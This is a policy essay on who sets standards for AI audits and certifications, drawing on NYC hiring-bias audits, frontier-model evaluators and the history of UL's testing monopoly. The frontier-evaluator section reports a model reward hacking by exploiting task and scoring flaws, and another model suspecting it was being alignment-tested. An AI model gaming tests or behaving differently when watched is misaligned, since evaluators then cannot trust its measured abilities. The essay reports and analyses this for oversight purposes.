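The best evidence so far comes from AIUC's own tests. Kvist says certain attacks succeed up to 25 percent of the time in the first round, and that failure rates often drop by 90 percent after AIUC helps the company add safeguards, which would reduce a 25 percent rate to 2.5 percent. That is a large improvement if it carries over to real use, but the companies knew what kind of attack to prepare for, and criminals won't limit themselves to AIUC's list. Kvist also says there are "no panaceas" and that the safeguards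 are still a research problem.

In its announcement, ElevenLabs says that 5,835 tests confirmed the agents' robustness, but not how many tests the agents failed. If the tests were spread evenly over 14 categories, each category had about 417. Even if an agent passed all 417 in one category, its true failure rate on such attacks could plausibly be as high as 0.7 percent. Across the more than three million agents on the company's platform, that rate could still mean many failures.

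There is even less evidence for UL 3115. UL issued two certificates in March 2026, based on a review of documents. It has good reason to wait before drawing conclusions from so few products, but its claim that they "establish a new benchmark for trustworthy, responsibly managed AI" was premature.

Insurance claims could eventually provide better evidence. It would be encouraging if certified companies made fewer claims than similar companies without a certificate, although careful companies are probably more likely to seek one. Copying the back-checks from Gujarat would be quicker. The insurers could pay an independent laboratory to attack a random sample of certified agents without warning, using methods that AIUC had not seen, and publish how often the attacks worked.

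## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires some employers to have their hiring software audited, whereas buyers can ignore a certificate from AIUC or UL. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. The law was the first of its kind in the United States, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026).

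The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explained how to do the audit in a rule that took effect on 5 July 2023. The department wrote the rule itself, without a standards committee, after two rounds of public comments. But the rule covers only part of the method, and auditors decide the rest during the audit.

### What the city requires

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". The definition excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the software, anyone who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and anyone with a financial interest in either. It doesn't mention audit fees, so the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor. It also doesn't require accreditation or set competence requirements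 like those in ISO/IEC 42006.

The main calculation is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose the hiring program assesses 100 people in each of four groups and selects 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. It has selected 55 percent of men and 50 percent of women, so the women's ratio is 50/55, or 0.91. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.91. The rule also requires a ratio for each combination of sex and race, and here the disparity is larger. Black women have a selection rate of 40 percent, against 60 percent for white women and Black men, so their ratio is 0.67.

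Some programs score each applicant and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates what share of each group scored above it. This "scoring rate" replaces the selection rate. In one of the city's examples, a program scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3 percent of men and 44.7 percent of women score above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.82.

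The rule sets no minimum ratio. In the same example, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the program without breaking the rule, though it might still be liable under discrimination law. Any pressure to improve has to come from applicants, journalists or lawyers who read the results, so the auditors' methods matter a lot.

### Two choices that can change the result

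An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the software assessed real candidates. These can come from one employer or from several that use the same software. An employer can rely on pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the software before. The city's own example seems to merge all the data into one table. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that this can blur differences between jobs and even between employers.

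This can hide a serious problem. Suppose a program screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Engineering | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse than men in both jobs, but most women applied for the job that is easier to get. When the auditor pools the data, women have the highest selection rate and men appear slightly disadvantaged, with a ratio of 0.89. The rule's calculations are a minimum, so an auditor may also report each job separately but doesn't have to.

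An employer may use test data if there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule doesn't set a numerical threshold for this, which in effect leaves the decision to the auditor. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, had asked whether the city would define "sufficient" data or leave it to the auditor's judgment.

An auditor may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the city's example of a program that screens résumés, the software selected 7 of 17 Native American women, an impact ratio of 0.789. That is the only ratio in the example below four fifths, and the auditor could leave it out because Native American women make up well under 2 percent of the roughly 2,570 applicants in the table.

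Allowing this makes sense because one more successful applicant would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But leaving out a small group can change every other group's result. Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people and selects 12 of the 15 in the smallest group, or 80 percent, along with 50 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. The ratios for white and Black applicants are 0.63 and 0.56 with the small group as the benchmark, and 1.00 and 0.90 without it.

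The summary must give the auditor's reason for leaving a group out, along with the group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader could recalculate the results with that group included. Pooling data across jobs is harder to undo, because the summary must explain where the data came from but doesn't have to include the figures for each job.

### What testers asked for and what they got

Testers had no vote on the rule, but they could comment on it like anyone else. The department published the letters it received in January 2023, with the senders' names, as *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, so outsiders can see which company asked for what. JTC 21 offers no comparable record.

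Testers seem to have had some influence on how the rule treats scores. The city's first draft used the ratio of the groups' average scores, which a vendor could have improved by adding the same number of points to everyone's score. If women average 40 and men 50, the ratio is 0.80. Adding 100 points to every score raises it to 140/150, or 0.93, without changing anyone's rank. TruEra, which made software for testing AI models, had objected to averages because of such problems of scale. In January 2023 it wrote that the new measure, based on the median, was in line with its recommendation from the previous October. The city may have had other reasons for the change, but people who test software tend to notice this kind of flaw.

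The new measure also has a weakness, which Credo AI, a seller of software for managing AI compliance, pointed out: employers rarely select everyone above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the women's ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the women's ratio for getting an interview is 0.25. Credo AI proposed also reporting the ratio at the 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, which would have needed no extra data. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* also records a concern from Holistic AI, an audit company, that the measure could be misleading when scores bunch around two values. The city kept the median as the only cutoff.

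The city did accept a smaller request from BABL AI, another audit company, to publish the number of applicants behind each scoring rate. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria and certification schemes, proposed its own classification of employment software, with 13 categories and 58 uses, but the city didn't adopt it.

Testers failed to get a wider scope for the rule, the change that would probably have earned them the most. The rule applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Read literally, this covers a score that counts for 20 percent of the decision if eight other factors count for 10 percent each, but not a score that counts for 49 percent if an interview counts for 51. BABL AI, TruEra, Credo AI and ForHumanity all objected. The law firm Proskauer noted that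 the city dropped one condition from its definition of AI but kept this narrow test.

The request for a wider scope was not necessarily self-serving, even though a wider scope would have given auditors more audits to sell, because others asked for much the same thing. They were the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for civil rights, and a law firm that represents workers.

The city's decision to require outside auditors also helped audit companies by guaranteeing them work. The first draft of the rules would have let a company's own staff do the audit if they had not helped to develop or use the software. ADP, a large payroll and personnel company, and the US Chamber of Commerce asked the city to return to that version, while BABL AI was pleased with the stricter one. It is hard to see, though, how an audit by the vendor's own employees could have counted as independent.

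The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, also wanted the city to set professional standards for auditors, but the final rule contains none. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, complained that software vendors, employers and companies hoping to do the audits had dominated the discussion, and that job seekers, whom the law is meant to protect, had hardly featured in it.

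### How auditors fill the gaps

The rule leaves auditors, or a future standards body, to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), one group of practising auditors describes writing its own audit criteria, based partly on the law and partly on its experience of testing for bias and assessing ethical risks. They think calculations alone are not enough to capture the effects of bias.

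Another auditor could reasonably disagree and calculate only the impact ratios, which are all the rule requires. An employer that wants to comply as cheaply as possible would probably hire the second auditor. As in Gujarat, the client chooses its auditor, but here it can also choose between audit methods.

One company's method can also spread to others. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their audit company, Eticas, collected audits done under Local Law 144, identified best practices and developed compliance software for employers, which adapts the company's auditing framework to the law. The authors also hope to help other cities and states write similar laws. If the software became popular, Eticas's choices would work much like a standard, but rivals and job seekers would have had no formal chance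 to object to them. Those choices may well be good, since few people have read as many of these audits.

For a study published in 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors who work under the law and found differing views in the field on what makes an auditor legitimate. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites this finding as one of the obstacles to effective audits. Interviews can uncover such disagreements, but they can't show how often an auditor's choices change a published ratio. That would require comparing many audits, and Groves and colleagues counted only nineteen in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

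### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, less than 5 percent in both cases. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the law's narrow definition. They don't have to publish that decision. Researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell a violation from an exemption.

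It also makes the published audits a poor guide to hiring software in general. An employer whose program has a ratio of 0.5 has a strong reason to conclude that the program only assists its recruiters and needs no audit. Because hardly any employers publish audits, a missing one doesn't look suspicious, unlike a missing certificate in Lizzeri's model.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found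 one. The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted a bias audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, has since taken over as commissioner, and the department has gained more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* named algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advised companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

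Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but it can't do much about how auditors calculate the results. The rule allows an auditor to pool two jobs and report a ratio of 1.00, or to report the jobs separately at 0.75 each. An inspector who repeated the pooled calculation would also get 1.00.

### Would a committee have been better?

The city kept testers out of the drafting, which probably had some benefits. ForHumanity's classification didn't become law, and no audit company could write its own product into the rule. But auditors still have considerable power over what an audit shows, and they use it separately for each client. On a committee, an auditor who wanted to pool data across jobs would have had to propose it as a clause. Other members could have objected, and the result would have applied to every auditor. In New York, an auditor can make the same decision unnoticed unless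 a reader of the summary knows to ask for the figures by job.

A committee could still have got this wrong, especially one full of software vendors, who would have liked pooled data. The city's process was more open than JTC 21's on the questions it covered, but it covered too few.

The city could still amend the rule to require separate ratios for each job with enough applicants, and to specify when auditors must leave out a small group instead of letting them choose. It would need auditors' advice on how many applicants are enough. If it published their letters again, everyone could see who had proposed which number.

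## Evaluators of the most capable AI models

An auditor in New York starts from the city's formula for impact ratios, but people who test the strongest AI models for dangerous abilities often have to invent the measure themselves. Only a few organisations do this work. METR, a non-profit, estimates how long a task a model can finish on its own. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive the people in charge of them, and SecureBio tests whether models know enough virology to help somebody make a biological weapon. Some governments also run testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

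Most evaluations of the most capable AI models follow no formal standard. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes what the Forum's members do and notes that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says there are still no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing".

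### Six hours or thirteen

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a given reliability. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

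If a law required extra security for any model with a time horizon above ten hours, whether it covered GPT-5.4 would depend on the law's clause about cheating. The clause could defensibly count cheating as failure, since a model that cheats hasn't done the task, or as success, since finding a hole in the scoring program takes some skill. Whoever drafts the clause needs to have watched many models cheat, and few people outside the developers and the evaluators have.

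Limits on how many tokens (fragments of text) a model can read and write during a test raise the same kind of problem. When the UK's institute increased a model's limit on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at 100 million. A standard that set a low limit would make models look safer than they are.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of these runs its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control runs. It is therefore hard to know how it would have answered without that suspicion.

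The tests also change quickly. METR has already expanded its set of tasks, replaced the software that runs them, and then retested the models. An ISO committee has up to 36 months to reach a final vote, so a test could easily change twice before the committee finishes its standard. The case for letting testers write the standards is therefore unusually strong here.

### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors with money, free use of its models, or both, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company says that no payment depends on the result. It also says that some assessors decline payment because of their "organizational philosophy", but doesn't name them.

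Evaluators who turn down such offers need donors. METR asks for donations on its website. In 2025 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy invited applications for grants, typically between $200,000 and $5 million, to improve the testing of AI capabilities. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a field that has to grow. It proposes that developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and supply the first money. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, though the Forum, as the developers' own association, would be an odd choice to run the fund for long.

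Commercial firms are also entering the field. Anthropic works with the consulting company Accenture, as well as METR and SecureBio, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, so even an unpaid evaluator could lose that access by writing a harsh report. Gyges (2026) raises this objection, among others, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

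### Rival drafts of the rules

With no formal standard, several groups have written their own rules for outside testing. Evaluators wrote one set, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. The non-profit research lab Transluce hosted the Forum's public launch and promised a new standard for independent evaluations there. Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and others.

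The developers' views appear in the Frontier Model Forum's report and in OpenAI's playbook, which OpenAI hopes will inform national and international standards. Researchers have a third version. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 matches the best of current practice. Fortune (2026) describes it as some outside testing with limited access.
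- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on what the company tells them, and examines the whole company as well as its models.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for those closest to the state of the art.

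The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, a non-profit think tank. AVERI doesn't carry out audits but wants to help set standards for them, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. At least nine of the 48 authors work for organisations that test or certify AI: three at METR, two at Apollo, two at AIUC, and one each at Transluce and UL Solutions. The paper notes that authorship doesn't mean agreement with every claim.

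The drafts differ most on access. In the Frontier Model Forum's version, developers bring in outsiders "where appropriate", at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the decision with the developer. Evaluators disagree. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a complaint by Conrad Stosz, AEF-1's lead author, and his co-authors that developers withhold information and demand results in very little time. Brundage and colleagues want access to increase with the assurance level, and say it can include the inside of the model, its training records, and interviews with staff.

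Deep access suits evaluators who can afford good security. A university group with three researchers might know a lot about deception in models but be unable to protect a company's trade secrets. Technology may help a little. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This prevents the developer from training its next model on the test.

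OpenAI's playbook deals more with method than with access. In one of its requests, good advice is hard to separate from self-interest. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own software for coding agents. It has a sound reason, since a model with poor tools looks less capable than it is, and users are likely to rely on Codex. But a standard that named Codex would tie every such test to one developer's product. OpenAI also suggests using Codex's command-line version to compare different companies' models. That version is open source, so rivals could at least inspect and run it, unlike the secret melanoma photographs in section 2.

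Kalkar and colleagues take one independence rule from Stosz and his co-authors, which bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly hold its shares. Brundage and colleagues go further, with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. A waiting period would make it harder to hire evaluators because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff. A ban on shareholdings is much easier for a non-profit to adopt, so it isn't surprising that evaluators settled on it first.

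*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators who work inside a developer so that they don't grow too familiar with their hosts. Frequent rotation would be difficult because so few people can do the job.

OpenAI is content to pay assessors itself. Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives urgently need to be explored, but in their summary they don't require one for level 1 or 2.

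Developers have the most power over what evaluators publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything, and they treat results from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and it lists reports by METR and Apollo that were published after such reviews. But OpenAI's control is strongest before a model is released, when a worrying result is most useful.

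Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports if the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full version. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a narrower proposal on disclosure that staff of METR and SecureBio helped write. It sets out what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests, including how they ran them and how the results affected their decisions. The proposal applies mainly to developers, so the evaluators who helped write it were mostly setting standards for others.

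METR had a high level of access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material.

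### Whose rules the new audits will follow

Until recently, developers could decline all outside testing. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

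The auditors will therefore start a month before the minimum standards arrive. Until then, each company and its auditor have to agree by contract on what the auditor will examine. Even afterwards, standards for internal controls may leave much of this undecided if they resemble ISO/IEC 42001 and cover how a company manages risk but not how to measure a model's abilities. In that case, someone would still have to choose between the 6-hour and 13-hour figures.

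OpenAI's first agreements suggest how such contracts may turn out. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, and said these fulfilled its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible and likes the choice of assessors. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised evaluators in September. A company that makes its own commitment and then negotiates the details can meet it without conceding much.

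An Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits each year from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries of them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify.

"Financially independent" could exclude only auditors who own shares in a developer or owe it money. Developers and auditors will both prefer this reading, which lets developers keep choosing and paying their auditors, as they usually do. The term could also exclude anyone who depends on developers' fees, in which case most commercial auditors would struggle to qualify after their first few clients.

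SB 315 audits are also meant to check compliance, so the requirements they check against matter a lot. California already requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, and to explain how they take account of standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the Illinois audits work similarly, the developer will write much of the text it is audited against, and the auditor will decide how to check it. Documents like AEF-1 and OpenAI's playbook could then count as best practice simply because few others exist.

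Something like this is already happening on a small scale. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) uses AEF-1 to assess testing projects in Africa and elsewhere. It acknowledges that the standard fits some of them imperfectly, because the drafters of AEF-1 had outside evaluations of developers' systems in mind.

Public bodies could supply an alternative. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an AI Office workshop in July 2026 on how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine national governments and the EU, none of which sell certificates, has published its own guidance in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). But guidance doesn't bind developers, and the institutes that write it also evaluate models and have their own preferred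 methods.

### Verifiers that bring their own methods

California has chosen to license private verifiers, though developers don't have to hire them. Under SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, a state agency has until 2028 to set the criteria for becoming an "independent verification organization". Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant submits the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency can suspend or remove a verifier that breaches appropriate standards or has a serious conflict of interest.

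Other American laws and bills divide the work differently. Kalkar and colleagues compare them, and the differences in who decides what to test are large:

| Law or bill | Who decides what verifiers test | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (in law) | Verifiers propose methods; a state agency decides whether they qualify | No |
| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | Verifiers choose which risks to assess | No |
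| Connecticut HB 5222 (in law) | The state sets the risk standards | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed, federal) | A federal centre, CAISI, develops frameworks and standards | Yes, every six months, if very large |

If verifiers can use their own methods, they can drop an outdated test without waiting for a legislature or a committee, and a newcomer with a better test can enter the market. In Lizzeri's model, such competition can force certifiers to reveal more information.

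One objection is that the developer chooses the verifier. If one verifier counts successes that a model achieved by cheating and another doesn't, a developer that wants a low figure will hire the second, even though both verifiers followed their approved methods. SB 813 allows the developer to pay market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. This condition is sensible, but it wouldn't have been enough in Gujarat, where an auditor could gain by satisfying a client and keeping its business.

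The rules for the verifiers themselves may also reflect who attends the meetings. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but it has to consult consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate".

Under SB 813, a licensed verifier's audit is relevant but not conclusive if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. This is much weaker than the EU's presumption of conformity, but a favourable audit could still help a developer a lot in court, which gives developers a reason to want an easy one. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, removing one of the few penalties for a careless report.

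Kalkar and colleagues argue that a verifier can't credibly approve its own staff, methods or licence. They would give these jobs to separate organisations. A standards body would set the minimum requirements, research institutes would check whether the test methods work, and an oversight body would license the verifiers and review a random sample of their work. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the verifier. This is close to the package that worked in Gujarat, but importantly adds a separate body to write the standard.

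The new institutions would also take a long time to build. Kalkar and colleagues admit that much of the necessary structure and knowledge doesn't exist yet, and the institutions would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. All four authors have a stake in the proposal. They belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and want verification to cover companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, which would mean far more work for evaluators. They say, though, that many uses of AI don't need an outside check.

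### A standards board or specialist groups

In a 2024 paper, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, David Manheim and colleagues proposed a permanent board that would keep revising auditing methods as AI changes. They argue that publishing one auditing standard after another could do harm, because the standards would contradict one another and fall behind the technology. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

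With such a board, evaluators could explain how models cheat, but the board would make the final decision on whether cheating counts. A developer couldn't escape a strict rule by changing auditors, because every auditor would apply the same one.

But the board's members would need to understand the tests, and most people who do have worked for a developer or an evaluator. If the board excluded them, it might make the kind of mistake that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn about in accuracy tests, such as setting a threshold without fixing the mix of cases. Cotra's point is a problem for the board too. If nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, making a poor test official could give it undeserved authority, and auditors might stop looking for a better one. The board could reduce that danger by letting auditors add their own tests to the compulsory ones.

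Researchers at Oxford have suggested a looser arrangement, in which formal standards bodies leave methods that change quickly to specialist intermediaries. ISO might, for instance, require a report to explain how the evaluator dealt with cheating, while a specialist group updated the list of known cheats every few months. This would solve the problem of speed and give the specialists' work a stable place in the system.

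The existing specialist groups mostly belong to interested parties. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers and the AI Evaluator Forum to the evaluators. The fast-moving part also contains many of the decisions that matter, as the 6 and 13 hours show, so a formal body that delegated it might control little more than the format of the report. It could keep more control by referring to a specialist group's text only if the group had published a draft, taken comments from outsiders and answered them. New York City published the comments it received with the senders' names, and a small specialist group could do that in a few weeks.

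### What is left when nobody pays

A non-profit evaluator that takes no fees avoids the most obvious temptation to write an easy standard. In the melanoma example, an easy standard brought in three times as many paying clients, but an evaluator without paying clients gains nothing from that. It also has no dividends to pay from extra audits.

There is also some evidence that METR is willing to disagree with the companies it evaluates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this even though Anthropic controls its access. However, this is only one review, and METR agreed with Anthropic on the more important question of catastrophic risk.

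Evaluators can have interests other than shareholdings. If a law adopted METR's time horizon, METR would earn nothing from licences, but its influence would grow and it would probably attract donors and good researchers. Donors may also shape what a non-profit measures, because they choose which proposals to fund. A rule about shareholdings can't reveal evaluators' attachment to their own measures. People who have spent years on a measure know its strengths better than anyone and may be slow to see when another would work better.

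Friendships between evaluators and AI company employees are even harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR deserves credit for disclosing them, but readers still have to guess how much they matter.

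Shared beliefs may affect a standard more than friendship does. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that warns of a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers think alike about which risks matter. Among the laws and bills they compared, the Illinois law and both federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks. An evaluator who sincerely believes these are the greatest dangers will write a standard about them and have no reason to feel any conflict of interest. A job applicant who was rejected by biased software might want the money and experts directed at other risks. Neither the evaluator nor the applicant is obviously wrong, which is a good reason not to let evaluators alone decide what an audit covers.

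Attachment to a method is easier to deal with, because other people can test the method. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private tasks so that models can't memorise the answers, but keeping tasks private also stops a rival from repeating the work. A public institute could hold the tasks and let a second team run them on the same model. If that team got 6 hours where METR got 13, everyone would at least know that the difference came from the evaluators' choices and not from the model.

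## Underwriters Laboratories and American workplace safety rules

A law that adopted METR's time horizon would give official force to one evaluator's measure. American workplace rules once went further and named the testers. In the early 1970s, they required certain equipment to be approved by either Underwriters Laboratories (UL) or Factory Mutual, a tester that belonged to a group of insurance companies. UL also wrote most of the standards for testing this equipment.

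MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, brought three lawsuits to end this arrangement. The fullest account of the lawsuits, Compliance Engineering Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), openly favors MET, and government documents contradict it in several places.

### How the two names got into the rules

UL began in 1894 and published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Safety Standards*. By the late 1970s it was a non-profit organisation with about 2,300 employees (Rawie, *Economics of the Product Certification Industry*, 1980). Manufacturers paid it to test their products and inspect their factories. Factory Mutual also wrote standards and tested against them, mainly for fire protection equipment.

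Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970. One of its first rules accepted electrical equipment if a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" had approved it, "such as, but not limited to" UL and Factory Mutual. Leonard Frier, a self-taught engineer who had founded the testing laboratory MET in 1959, wanted to sell such approvals too, but the rule didn't explain how other laboratories could qualify.

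Compliance Engineering Magazine quotes only this open-ended wording, which makes MET's position look better than it was. OSHA later found UL and Factory Mutual named in 23 provisions. Its 1988 rule shows that 13 of these named no one else, and only two of the 13 added "or equivalent" (Federal Register, 1988). Under one of the 13, a vehicle carrying explosives could carry only fire extinguishers that UL or Factory Mutual had approved.

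In 1973 OSHA issued a procedure for accrediting other laboratories. It drew more than 130 comments, many of them critical. MET applied for accreditation on 1 May 1974, and about a month later OSHA proposed to revoke the procedure. OSHA never revoked the procedure or used it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, complained to OSHA in 1976. OSHA's head, Morton Corn, replied that the agency had no interest in limiting competition and promised a careful study. The FTC complained again in 1977, and Corn's successor, Eula Bingham, promised a fair solution within months. Five years later the names were still in the rules.

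### Two lawsuits and a new rule

MET sued in 1982. In a settlement of April 1983, OSHA agreed to work on a rule that would delete the names and create a workable way for other laboratories to qualify. The schedule called for a final rule by 9 March 1984. (A slide in OSHA's *NRTL Program History and Background* says that a court ordered the change in 1983, but the court order came four years later.)

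In January 1984, OSHA admitted in an analysis of its own rules that they had "effectively established an OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly". It added that this might even be a monopoly, since for some equipment, only one of the two laboratories did the testing.

The Federal Register shows that OSHA held three days of hearings in September and October 1984, took written evidence until the end of the year, and had a consultant's economic report by May 1985, although Compliance Engineering Magazine says everything "inexplicably" stopped in mid-1984. OSHA had also proposed much more than MET had asked for. *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials; Proposed Rulemaking* (1984) set out a complete overhaul, including new federal rules on test methods, and OSHA later dropped most of the overhaul as too cumbersome. That explains some of the delay, but hardly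 the two and a half years after the economic report.

MET sued again in 1987. The government's lawyer argued that protecting workers was more important than "some competitive interest in the business community". Judge Joseph Young said the stalling had to stop, and in December he ordered OSHA to finish within 120 days.

The new rule, summarised in OSHA's *Safety Testing* (1988), appeared on 12 April 1988. It replaced the two names with the general term "nationally recognized testing laboratory" and let any laboratory apply to OSHA for that status. An applicant had to be able to do the tests, follow up on products after approving them, and handle complaints fairly. It also had to be completely independent of the manufacturers and of the employers who used the equipment. UL did not resist the change. Its representative had told the hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named," and had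 asked for the name to be taken out.

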